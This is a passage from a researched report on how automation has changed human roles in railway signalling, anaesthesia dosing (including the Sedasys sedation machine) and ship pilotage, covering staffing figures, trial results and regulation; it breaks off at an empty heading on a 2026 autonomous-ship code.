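The experiment is weaker evidence about disruption than its design suggests. The simulator produced one score for the whole half-hour, so Balfe and colleagues could not tell how well anyone performed after the platform closed. They also chose a disruption that needed little talking and no emergency rules, although both are a large part of a real incident. No condition ran ARS without a signaller, so the results cannot show how much the signaller added. Six participants are in any case too few to settle these questions, although they were experts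 who controlled the same area in their daily work.

### How often signallers step in

For the 2010 thesis, Balfe also watched signallers at work in four centres with ARS. An observer recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds during 24 late-afternoon sessions of about 90 minutes each. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 11 per cent planning, 8 per cent communicating, 22 per cent on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading, and 9 per cent, or about eight minutes a session, intervening. Most sessions were free of trouble and none had a serious incident, so the intervention figure applies to good operating conditions.

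Signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of a session intervening, and even those at the same workstation, at the same hour and with much the same trains, differed widely. One chose not to use ARS at all. Much of the intervention therefore came down to personal style, and some may have been unnecessary. Some signallers found monitoring dull, and one sometimes switched ARS off on quiet weekends to have something to do, but none stayed away from the desk for as long as three minutes.

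Twenty-one signallers completed a questionnaire on their trust in ARS, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they scored it 4.57 for performing well in normal running and 1.67 in disturbed conditions. "I trust ARS" scored 2.90, close to neutral. Signallers who intervened little trusted ARS more and said they understood it better than those who intervened a lot. The two groups differed on seven of the 19 questions, compared with about one expected by chance. Understanding ARS may lead signallers to intervene less, or those who intervene less may see fewer reasons to doubt it.

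The signallers trusted the interlocking more than they trusted Automatic Route Setting (ARS). One said, "I trust the interlocking 100%, the ARS I wouldn't say 100%". A bad decision by ARS can delay trains or send one the wrong way, but the interlocking prevents it from setting a conflicting route, so a regulator needs far less evidence to approve it. If certification were the main obstacle to automation, the choice of which train goes first should have become fully automatic long ago. It has not, which suggests that the main obstacles are the quality of the software, the cost of replacing it, and the need for someone to handle equipment failures.

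### Fewer signal boxes, but not fewer signallers

Britain has been closing signal boxes for most of the past eighty years. Minnis gives the number of mechanical boxes in 1948 and 1970, and a ministerial answer in Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, covers 1980 to 1993. The 2011 figures come from Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011). The latest headcount comes from *Signaller vacancy estimator tool gives green light for Network Rail recruitment plans*, an undated page by The Workforce Development Trust, a charity that helps Network Rail plan its recruitment up to 2030.

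| Year | Signal boxes | Signallers |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Over 10,000 (mechanical only) | |
| 1970 | 4,000 (mechanical only) | |
| 1980 | 1,855 | 7,599 |
| 1993 | 1,033 | 4,941 |
| 2011 | About 800 | About 6,000 |
| Latest | | 6,000 |

Between 1980 and 1993 the number of signal boxes fell by 44 per cent and the number of signallers by 35 per cent, less than the 46 per cent fall in railway staff as a whole. The remaining signalling jobs were also more senior, with the share in the lowest grade falling from 22 to 9 per cent and the share in the highest rising from 6 to 15 per cent. The apparent increase in signallers after 1993 is less certain, because the later figures are round numbers and may include different grades.

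In 2011 Network Rail announced that 14 operating centres would replace nearly all of the remaining signal boxes. Railnews reported that the change would take more than two decades, cost £1.1 billion and reduce the signalling workforce to 2,000. Network Rail expected to save at least £200 million a year by 2030, when four fifths of the project should be complete, and £250 million a year by the 2040s. The RMT union said it would accept no compulsory redundancies. Network Rail was confident enough to market its experience. Network Rail Consulting's *Operating Strategy* offered clients advice on "headcount reduction on a large scale".

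The project still has years to run, but the staffing projection already looks badly wrong. Network Rail has 6,000 signallers and recruits 500 or more a year. Signal boxes have continued to close. RailUK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade* describes how control moved from two nineteenth-century boxes to the York centre, where each signaller took 72 hours of training to learn the new area. That much training for about six miles of railway suggests why signallers' knowledge of a place limits how much track one person can take on. According to Stewart (2025), writing for the regulator, rail accident investigators have since recommended research into what experienced signallers know.

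Renewal of the equipment has also been slow. In July 2026, Network Rail's *Our Delivery Plan for digital signalling in CP7 Year 3 update* (2026) still described a move "from strategy and planning into mobilisation and delivery". Digital signalling sends the driver's permission to proceed to a screen in the cab, so it does not by itself replace the signaller. Newer traffic management software comes closer to doing so, because it predicts conflicts over a wide area and works out ways to resolve them. The regulator expects it to reduce signallers' workload, but railways also want it for other reasons, including extra capacity. In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Christian Roth, then managing director of South West Trains, estimated that traffic management combined with advice to drivers could add 5 or 10 per cent to capacity. If a railway uses that capacity to run more trains,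 some of the labour saving disappears.

The Netherlands has made automatic route setting the normal method on most of its main network. Instead of setting routes themselves, Dutch dispatchers now update a digital plan of train movements, and software sets the routes from it. Dispatchers still decide what to change when trains run late. The country has had more trouble with in-cab signalling. A witness told the Transport Committee that it had bought three versions that were incompatible with one another.

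Britain's 6,000 signallers look after about 20,000 miles of track. A post that someone must fill day and night needs roughly five people, so about 1,200 signallers are probably on duty at any moment, each covering some 17 miles on average. Routine route setting is a shrinking part of their work. Network Rail's *Signallers*, a recruitment page, mentions responding to trespassers and closing lines so that maintenance staff can reach the track. Where automatic route setting is in use, the signaller can overrule it at any time by removing a train from its control, blocking a route or switching the system off. The signaller cannot overrule the interlocking, and regains responsibility for keeping trains apart only when the equipment fails.

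## Anaesthesia: machines that dose patients and the people who stay in the room

Anaesthesia has no equivalent of the stopped train, the safe state that a fault in a railway signalling system usually produces. If a drug pump stops during an operation, the patient may wake up while still paralysed, and if it gives too much, their blood pressure may collapse. Engineers have automated the dosing anyway, and in most trials the machine has kept patients closer to a target than an anaesthetist working by hand. The machines on sale for use in surgery still need an anaesthetist's supervision. Sedasys, a sedation machine that its makers hoped could be used without an anaesthetist, stayed on the US market for only about a year and a half.

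### The loop in the operating theatre

General anaesthesia combines unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation. Anaesthetists who give it entirely through a vein commonly use propofol for unconsciousness, remifentanil for pain relief and rocuronium for muscle relaxation.

Monitors measure vital signs such as blood pressure and blood oxygen directly. To measure muscle relaxation, a device sends four electrical pulses to a nerve and counts the twitches that follow. Depth of unconsciousness is harder to measure. The usual proxy is the bispectral index (BIS), which software calculates from the brain's electrical activity on a scale from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Pain relief has no accepted index, so they judge it by watching for sudden rises in pulse and blood pressure.

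The anaesthetist then has to work out what the readings mean. The same fall in blood pressure may be a sign of too much propofol, which calls for a lower dose, or of bleeding, which calls for fluid or blood.

The anaesthetist acts on that judgement by adjusting the pumps and the ventilator, but may also have to restore the patient's breathing by hand. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and slack tissue can block the throat. Within minutes, someone must lift the chin, push air in with a mask and bag, or pass a tube into the windpipe. None of the dosing machines described below can do this.

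### How a machine doses propofol

In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration, and the pump calculates the infusion rate using a mathematical model of the body. The pump does not measure the drug's effect, and patients differ from the models. In *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, Šafránková and Bruthans (2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no model that was best for every group of patients.

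Closed-loop control adds the missing measurement. Many systems use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (2026) describes as three corrections based on the error, the gap between the measured value and the target. For propofol, the formula can be written as:

rate = R₀ + Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (change in e per minute)

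Here *e* is the BIS reading minus the target, R₀ is the starting rate, and the three K values set how strongly the machine reacts. The first correction responds to the present error. The second grows as long as the error lasts, which allows for patients who need more drug than usual. The third responds to whether the BIS reading is rising or falling.

Suppose a 70 kg patient has a target BIS of 50 and a starting rate of 6 mg of propofol per kg per hour, with illustrative K values of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1. The BIS has been at 60 for two minutes, so *e* is 10, the accumulated error is 20 and the change is zero. The new rate is 6 + 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 7.4 mg/kg/h, which raises the pump from 42 to about 52 ml an hour. A minute later the BIS has dropped to 54. The error is now 4, the accumulated error is about 27 and the BIS is falling by 6 points a minute, so the rate becomes 6 + 0.4 + 0.54 − 0.6, or about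 6.3. The machine cuts the dose while the patient is still above the target because some of the drug has yet to take effect.

That delay is the main difficulty in designing such a system. A controller that doesn't account for it keeps adding propofol and overshoots. The Italian system in *BIS Controlled Closed Loop Simultaneous Administration of Propofol and Remifentanil* uses a PID controller to set the rates of both drugs from the BIS alone. A Japanese system fits a curve for each patient that relates the estimated amount of propofol at its site of action to the BIS, and keeps updating the curve during the operation.

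### Closed-loop systems compared with anaesthetists

Evidence that machines can keep anaesthesia at a target level goes back decades. *Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2011 review, described closed loops as "at least as good as manual control". *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) based the conclusion in its title on a randomised trial of 180 surgical patients at three Chinese centres. A multicentre trial of 242 patients, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* (2024), also found that the closed loop kept the BIS within 10 points of its target for considerably longer.

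Results in children vary. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (2024) summarises earlier studies, including one of 42 patients aged 7 to 14 in which the closed loop kept the BIS between 40 and 60 for longer than manual dosing did. In another, of 40 children having heart surgery, both methods kept the BIS in a similar range, but the closed loop used less propofol.

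The most ambitious system automates all three drugs. Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviewed a trial of it in 123 patients at five hospitals. According to PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), anaesthesia counted as adequate when the BIS was between 35 and 55, heart rate and blood pressure did not jump, and exactly one of four electrical pulses to a nerve produced a twitch.

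| Share of operating time | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation adequate | 96% | 90% |
| Pain relief adequate | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation adequate | 91% | 72% |
| All three adequate | 87% | 65% |

Most of the machine's large lead over the anaesthetists in the bottom row comes from muscle relaxation. The trial counted zero or two twitches as failure, though an anaesthetist might reasonably tolerate either for a while. It also judged sedation mainly by the same index that guided the machine's dosing. Patients did not wake sooner after automatic dosing (9.4 minutes against 8.4). Fewer of them had adverse events (90 per cent against 100 per cent), and *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023) reports that difference as significant, but the most common event was pain from the surgery.

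More recent results are mixed. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (2025) describes a trial in burn surgery where the machine gave only the painkiller. The BIS was on target 37 per cent of the time with the machine and 43 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that automating one drug need not improve the whole anaesthetic, but it doesn't count against propofol loops, since the machine was not controlling propofol.

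A 2026 meta-analysis, *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, covers machines that give drugs to raise blood pressure. The machines kept pressure in range for longer, but the pooled trials showed no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care. The trials may have been too small to detect a difference. A hospital that buys a closed-loop system can therefore expect steadier readings, but the evidence that its patients will do better is much weaker.

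### The systems on sale

The most widely available system, Et Control, is made by a General Electric company and controls anaesthetic gas. The anaesthetist sets target levels of oxygen and anaesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath, and software adjusts the gas supply to reach them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 17 March 2022, according to the FDA's *Et Control*. It was already on the market in 101 other countries, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Et Control*. In a US trial with 208 patients, it reached the targets faster than manual control and held them at least about as well.

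Et Control automatically adjusts the delivery of anaesthetic gas according to how much the patient breathes out. It does not measure the anaesthetic's effect, so the anaesthetist still judges whether the patient is deeply enough asleep. In 2019 the medicines regulator also warned that the software might deliver the wrong concentration and leave a patient inadequately anaesthetised, according to NICE, which advises the British health service.

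Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) recommended approval of the three-drug system in August 2022, and the manufacturer, Nihon Kohden, put it on sale in July 2023. It is not approved for the sickest patients, pregnant women or heart surgery. An anaesthesiologist must supervise it and be able to take over the pumps at once. The PMDA concluded that it was "unlikely to shorten the working hours of anesthesiologists". The agency also worried that the proposed name, Robotic Anesthesia Software, might suggest that a robot was replacing anaesthesiologists, and settled on Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia.

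Chinese doctors also use closed-loop propofol pumps. *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* (2025) describes one that adjusted the dose during stomach examinations to hold the BIS near 60. But progress has been slower than developers hoped. When a Canadian team first used a fully automated system on a patient in 2008, HospiMedica's *First Fully Automated Anesthesia System* reported that a commercial version might be available within five years. Japan's three-drug system took fifteen years, and it still needs an anaesthetist.

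### Sedasys

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, designed Sedasys to sedate patients during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy of the throat and stomach, a much simpler job than surgery. These patients mostly need to be calm and comfortable, and a nurse can give them midazolam and an opioid under the direction of the doctor doing the examination. Propofol wears off faster, but its US label restricts it to people with training in general anaesthesia, so using it normally means paying for an anaesthetist. Sedasys would let the nurse and the examining doctor give propofol themselves. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) put the number of candidate patients in the United States at 15 million.

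According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), a team member entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. The initial limit was 75 micrograms per kg per minute (4.5 mg/kg/h), close to the bottom of the 4 to 10 mg/kg/h range that the Japanese label gives for maintaining general anaesthesia.

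Sedasys monitored breathing, blood oxygen, pulse and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by using a voice and a vibrating handset to prompt the patient to squeeze a switch, and it limited dose increases according to the response. If blood oxygen fell to 92 per cent, it paused the propofol and later resumed at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it shut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could reduce the dose by itself, but a person had to increase it. When blood pressure fell, it sounded an alarm and left the drug running, and the doctor had to find out whether a reflex had caused the fall.

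The main trial ran at eight US centres in 2007 and randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation. The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long blood oxygen fell below 90 per cent.

| Colonoscopy patients | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean oxygen shortfall score | 17.8 | 98.8 |
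| Patients with low oxygen for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Mean recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92 | 76 |

For upper endoscopy the score also favoured Sedasys, but not significantly. No Sedasys patient died or was admitted to hospital. Twelve of the 496 were sedated more deeply than intended, some of them too deeply to respond to a painful squeeze, compared with 5 of the 504 other patients. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance.

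The trial compared Sedasys with a nurse giving older drugs, so it could not show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol. The machine also had a good deal of human help. In 77 per cent of colonoscopies, staff pressed a button for at least one extra dose, and those doses made up 27 per cent of the propofol.

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in favour of approving the machine, with conditions. All ten members agreed that one person should do nothing but monitor the patient and manage the airway. Even the machine's supporters thus assumed that a person would be there to step in, and they disagreed with its critics mainly about who that person had to be.

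The FDA turned the device down in February 2010, as The Hospitalist reported. Its objections were that the unintended deep sedation did not justify letting a wider group of staff give propofol, and that nobody had tested whether the proposed training would prepare them for it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the decision. Its own concerns, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, included the machine's inability to prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. Johnson & Johnson replied that the letter did not mean the FDA had found Sedasys unsafe, as Tsikitas, in *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, reported, and appealed. The FDA scheduled a hearing for December 2011 and then cancelled it in a notice, FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation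 System* (2011). Further negotiation led to approval on 3 May 2013, on these terms:

- The patient had to be an adult who was healthy or had only mild disease.
- The team could use it only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, with minimal to moderate sedation.
- A specially trained team member had to look after the sedation and take no part in the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

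The FDA was willing to reconsider the last condition after two more studies. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm would keep the condition in place. The other was to follow 7,430 patients and show with 99 per cent confidence that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. Two rescues would be enough to fail that study, although a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would produce about seven.

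Johnson & Johnson launched Sedasys on 13 October 2014, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, and only a handful of US hospitals bought it. In May 2015 the company had to issue a safety notice because some disinfectants were degrading the control unit's plastic. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists this as a recall in the FDA's most serious class. The company withdrew the product in March 2016.

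### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys's main advantage was supposed to be its price. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $2,000 per procedure with an anaesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with Sedasys. A hospital could make that saving only if it was already paying for an anaesthesiologist and could stop. A clinic that used a nurse and midazolam would have spent more by switching to Sedasys, in exchange for quicker recovery. The machine could also be used only where an anaesthesia professional was on site and free to respond. This requirement removed much of the saving, so it is hard to tell how far certification, rather than weak savings, explains Sedasys's failure.

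The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also blames the narrow range of permitted procedures and the machine's inability to increase the dose. Neither seems decisive, because colonoscopy and endoscopy are very common and staff could raise the dose themselves. The restriction to light sedation probably mattered more. Doctors preferred Sedasys to midazolam, but it may have been worse for those used to working with an anaesthetist, who could use propofol to keep a patient more deeply asleep and lying still.

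The effect of professional opposition is harder to judge. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC, describes "tremendous pushback" from anaesthesiologists, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The advisory panel supported the device despite their objections, and the FDA based its refusal on the deep sedation seen in the company's own trial. Opposition may have done more damage after approval, because every customer then needed the cooperation of the anaesthesiologists the machine was meant to bypass.

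The company said it withdrew Sedasys for strategic reasons. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, quotes a spokesperson on putting money into "high growth" products, and notes that a month earlier Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business. This explains the timing, but the company would presumably have kept a machine that was selling well. Regulators in Europe and Canada had approved Sedasys three years before the FDA did, but access to those markets did not save it, which is some evidence that American rules were not the only cause.

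### Monitors and the duty to stay in the room

Professional standards would have kept an anaesthetist in the operating theatre even if the machines had been better. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for basic monitoring in 1986, a year after Harvard's teaching hospitals drew up their own. The first standard requires qualified anaesthesia personnel to be in the room throughout every general anaesthetic because a patient's condition can change quickly. It allows remote observation when a hazard in the room, such as radiation, would endanger staff. The second requires continual checks of oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature. British guidelines and the joint standards of the World Health Organization and the world federation of anaesthesia societies also call for an anaesthesia provider to be present throughout. These are professional rules, not statutes,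 but courts may consult them in malpractice cases.

The standards treat monitors as an aid to the person in the room. The effect of any one monitor is difficult to prove, although most anaesthetists would agree with *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (2020) that technology made anaesthesia "possible, then safe". John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, reported in 1989 that the hospitals had seen ten serious accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the later group would have had about three, so the difference could be due to chance. In 1993 Moller and colleagues published a randomised trial of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen, with 20,802 patients. Staff with an oximeter detected low oxygen 19 times as often as staff without one, but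 the trial found no significant reduction in deaths or in complications overall.

These results also suggest why better monitoring did not remove the job. An oximeter shows that oxygen is falling but does not show whether the breathing tube has slipped, kinked or gone too far down, so an earlier warning helps only if someone is close enough to find the problem and fix it.

Closed-loop dosing could still change how many patients each anaesthetist looks after. *Enhanced SynPID* suggests that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room. Under the American standard, another qualified person would have to stay with each patient. That person could be a nurse anaesthetist, an arrangement the two professions have long fought over.

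In Japan, developers promote automation as a remedy for a shortage of anaesthesiologists. PMDA's 2022 report gives about 11,700 anaesthesiologists and 2.38 million general anaesthetics a year. *Development of Robotic Anesthesia System for Circulation Control* (2025), a report for AMED, the Japanese agency that funds medical research, gives about 13,000 and 2.85 million. If the figures are comparable, the number of anaesthesiologists has grown by about a tenth, and the number of anaesthetics per anaesthesiologist by 8 per cent. In the AMED project's tests, automatic control of blood pressure was no worse than manual control, but the report still says that a doctor must watch the patient's overall condition by eye.

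## Ship piloting: local pilots, remote pilotage and ships without crews

Ship piloting offers unusually direct evidence on what the job needs a person for, and on whether that person has to be on board. A pilot joins a master who is already qualified to navigate, whereas an anaesthetist is often the only person in the operating theatre who can do the anaesthetist's job. The ship also has satellite positioning accurate to a few metres, an electronic chart that shows its position against the surrounding depths, and an autopilot that can hold a course across an ocean. Even ports with compulsory pilotage let some masters go without a pilot, and several countries have tested pilots who work from shore.

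### What a pilot adds

The ship's equipment is less useful in a harbour than at sea. The chart shows the depth at the last survey, but silt may have built up since. The satellite receiver shows where the ship is, but not how the current around the next bend will push its stern. The autopilot steers with the rudder, which becomes less effective as the ship slows because less water flows past it. A master may visit the port once a year, while the pilot works there every week and has handled many kinds of ship at low speed.

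The pilot also coordinates the arrival, directing the tugs and agreeing movements with the vessel traffic service (VTS), the shore staff who monitor shipping in busy waters. These exchanges are often in a language the crew doesn't speak. Törmä, who worked as a designer on a Finnish remote pilotage project, adds in *The harder half of remote pilotage* (2026) that a pilot on the bridge feels how the ship responds to wind and current, and can tell from the master's posture whether an order has registered.

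### One approach, from boarding to berth

Suppose a loaded bulk carrier, 200 metres long and 32 metres wide, is bound for a river port. A pilot boat meets it outside the channel, and the pilot climbs a ladder up the ship's side. On the bridge, the pilot and the master discuss the passage plan, the berthing plan, what to do if something fails and which language to use. The pilot then gives helm and engine orders, and the helmsman repeats each one. The master watches and can overrule the pilot.

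The pilot has to choose a speed for the channel. A ship sinks lower in the water as it moves, an effect called squat. A common rule of thumb for narrow channels is:

squat in metres = C × V² / 50

Here V is the speed in knots. C is the fraction of a box drawn around the underwater hull that the hull fills, about 0.8 for a bulk carrier. Going slower leaves more water under the keel. But a slower ship must also point further into a cross-current to stay on its track, so it takes up more of the channel's width. If the ship draws 11 metres in 13 metres of water and the current runs across the channel at 1 knot, the choice looks like this:

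| Speed | Squat | Water left under the keel | Width taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 1.6 m | 0.4 m | 52 m |
| 8 knots | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 57 m |
| 6 knots | 0.6 m | 1.4 m | 65 m |

Software does these calculations easily, and many pilots bring a tablet that can do them. Knowing the right inputs is harder, such as how strongly the current runs at a given bend an hour after high water, or how slowly a given ship responds to its rudder.

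Near the port, tugs attach their lines and the pilot slows the ship until the rudder has little effect. From then on the pilot steers mainly by directing the tugs, perhaps ordering one to pull at the stern while another pushes at the bow, so that the ship turns almost on the spot. The ship must touch the quay gently, because at 30 centimetres a second it has nine times the energy it has at 10. The pilot's work ends when mooring lines hold the ship alongside.

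Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In piloting, machines now acquire most of the information, while the pilot does much of the analysis and makes most of the decisions. Other people carry out those decisions on the pilot's spoken orders, so a computer replacing the pilot would have to direct the tugs as well as the ship.

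### Compulsory pilotage and exemptions

Britain's Pilotage Act 1987 lets each harbour authority decide whether ships must take a pilot, though it cannot require one on ships under 20 metres long. An authority that makes pilotage compulsory must normally grant an exemption certificate to any deck officer with enough skill, experience and local knowledge to pilot the ship. It cannot demand more of the applicant than of its own pilots. The certificate lasts at most a year. The typical holder is a ferry master who enters the same harbour every day.

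A large share of traffic can sail without pilots. In Finland, 35.1 per cent of traffic to coastal harbours had a pilot in 2018, according to PortNews' *Finnpilot invests in safety work and the digitalisation of navigation* (2019). Finnpilot, the state pilotage company, handled 25,616 assignments that year, averaging 19 nautical miles. The other two thirds of traffic probably included ships too small to need a pilot as well as ships whose masters were exempt from using one, so the share with exempt masters was probably below two thirds.

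The exemptions suggest that the rule is closely tied to one part of the risk, unfamiliarity with local waters. Authorities require local knowledge but not a separate person to supply it. This counts against the idea that compulsory pilotage exists mainly to give pilots work, although pilots' associations have an interest in how many certificates authorities grant.

Pilotage rules take less account of other parts of the risk. A master exempt from taking a pilot has no second expert to catch mistakes, and may be tired after a night at sea. Fixed thresholds are also crude. The Danish Maritime Authority lists pilotage in Greenland as compulsory for ships with more than 250 passengers, but a ship carrying 240 is hardly any safer. In the main Danish straits, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, recommends that ships drawing 11 metres or more take a pilot on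 the deep-water route, but international law prevents Denmark from requiring this of ships that are only passing through, whatever the risk.

Better equipment does not qualify a ship for an exemption. The British certificate goes to a deck officer, so a company could not apply for one on behalf of its software, even if the software matched any pilot's knowledge of a harbour. The certification explanation predicts this sort of obstacle, though it will only matter once such software exists.

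### Piloting from shore

Remote pilotage keeps the pilot but moves the work to a control centre, so the pilot no longer has to climb a ladder in rough seas or spend hours travelling to and from ships. Törmä notes that the Netherlands has run shore-based pilotage for years, although The Maritime Executive's *Denmark Approves World's First Trial of "Remote Pilotage"* (2025) described piloting as an in-person task until then.

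The law has been fairly easy to adapt because pilots in most waters only advise the master. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om forsøg med landbaseret lodsning*, a Danish order of April 2024, defines pilotage as advice on navigation and manoeuvring, whether the pilot gives it on board, from another ship or from land. It sets strict conditions for trials without a pilot on board:

- The pilotage company must first have run trials with a pilot on board as well.
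- Each remote pilot needs at least five years' experience in the area.
- The ship must take part voluntarily.
- The company must show that the pilot can follow the ship's situation without critical delay, and that it can stop the trial if safety limits are not met.
- An independent evaluator must assess the trial within six months of its end.

In May 2025, Denmark's state pilotage company, DanPilot, won approval for a trial of remote pilotage. According to Danelec, which supplies the technology, the ship's voyage data recorder transmits its course, speed and position to a control centre in Randers, where the pilot uses them to advise the bridge. The trial was to include about 50 pilotages over up to 18 months, with ships drawing less than 13 metres in the Kattegat and western Baltic. It covered only transits that ships could legally make without a pilot.

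In April 2026 DanPilot was still waiting for permission to use remote pilotage operationally. Its *Technical Solution for Remote Pilotage Communication and Data Integration* (2026) describes the service as a supplement to statutory pilotage. If the trial ran its full term, it ended in November 2026, and the independent evaluation is due by about May 2027.

According to Rinkinen in *Remote Pilotage*, a book from the Finnish pilots' association, Finnish law already allows remote pilotage with a permit from the transport agency, but no international rules cover it. Finnpilot is preparing to offer a service. Novia University of Applied Sciences, which coordinated the project, announced afterwards in *Remote Pilotage Places Higher Demands on the Pilot* (2026) that the technology was ready. Törmä, who worked on the project, gives a more guarded account.

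The Finnish researchers ran 17 simulator exercises between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Eight used conventional pilotage, six used remote pilotage and three concerned cooperation with vessel traffic services. Three licensed pilots took turns. In the remote runs, instructors added drifting satellite positions, compass faults, sudden fog and a deliberate steering error for the pilot to catch from shore. The pilot could not see the rudder angle in any of these runs. In half of them the pilot also had no camera view, and participants called those some of the most demanding piloting they had ever done.

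Törmä concludes that the main drawback of remote pilotage is the added mental workload, since the pilot has to get from instruments or conversation what a glance around the bridge would have shown. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much workload distance itself adds. The researchers deliberately added faults to make the remote runs harder than the conventional ones, and these faults caused some of the extra workload.

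Masters and co-pilots sometimes lowered their voices or switched from English to Finnish to settle a matter between themselves before speaking to the pilot again. In one run, Törmä, who was observing, took a phone call and left a laptop microphone open. The stray talk interrupted the bridge team so often that they lost their shared understanding of the situation.

The project tested cameras and data links in four live trials on the 160-metre bulk carrier MS Viikki, but nobody piloted the ship from shore. In difficult light, the camera view was possibly better than the view from the bridge. The trials also showed that, besides having working equipment, a remote pilot must be able to tell immediately whether the instruments can be trusted. The project recommended limiting the service to fairways of manageable complexity and keeping enough crew on the bridge to avoid overloading the master,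 so remote pilotage of this kind still depends on people aboard.

*Shore-based navigational support*, from the Swedish Maritime Administration (Sjöfartsverket), describes a 38 million kronor project on remote pilotage that ended in April 2026 and aimed to complement traditional pilotage. According to conference notes from Sjöfartsverket (2024), the researchers were studying whether someone ashore could guide a ship all the way to the quay and assist more than one ship at once. Sjöfartsverket urged caution about the results of its mid-term risk analysis, which drew on simulations.

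Remote pilotage would reduce the number of pilots most if each could assist several ships at once. A remote pilot who guides one ship at a time saves travel, but one who can safely guide two could halve the number of pilots on duty. Remote pilotage might also create work for pilots. Lahtinen, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Piloting in an Intelligent Fairway*, see commercial potential in using it to replace the exemptions that experienced captains now hold. Ships that currently sail without a pilot would then have one ashore.

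### Crewless ships in commercial service

Norwegian companies have gone further and moved the crew ashore. In *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, Fenstad (2026) reported in May that Reach Subsea's first two crewless vessels were sailing in the North Sea and Australian waters. The company had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control as it would with a crew aboard. Operators on shore supervise these small vessels, which do underwater inspection and survey work and do not carry cargo between ports.

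Cargo ships have progressed more slowly. The best-known example is the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that works a short route on the Norwegian coast. In 2017 its owner expected that it could operate fully autonomously from 2020, but it entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article by Kasimatis for the ship classification society DNV, still describes it as operating under human supervision.

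Other projects are demonstrations. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reports that an autonomous inland container vessel navigated through the port of Rotterdam. In Helsinki, the passenger ferry Suomenlinna II was steered from a control centre on land during trials but was due to return to its onboard controls for normal service, according to Baird Maritime's *Helsinki City Transport's remotely operated ferry completes initial trials*. Few ships yet operate remotely or without a crew, though the number of successful trials is growing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

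A short fixed route makes automation easier because engineers can study one harbour in detail. It also makes a pilotage exemption easier to earn, because a ferry master learns the harbour through repeated visits. For a bulk carrier that visits thirty ports a year, the engineers or the master would need that knowledge of every port.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

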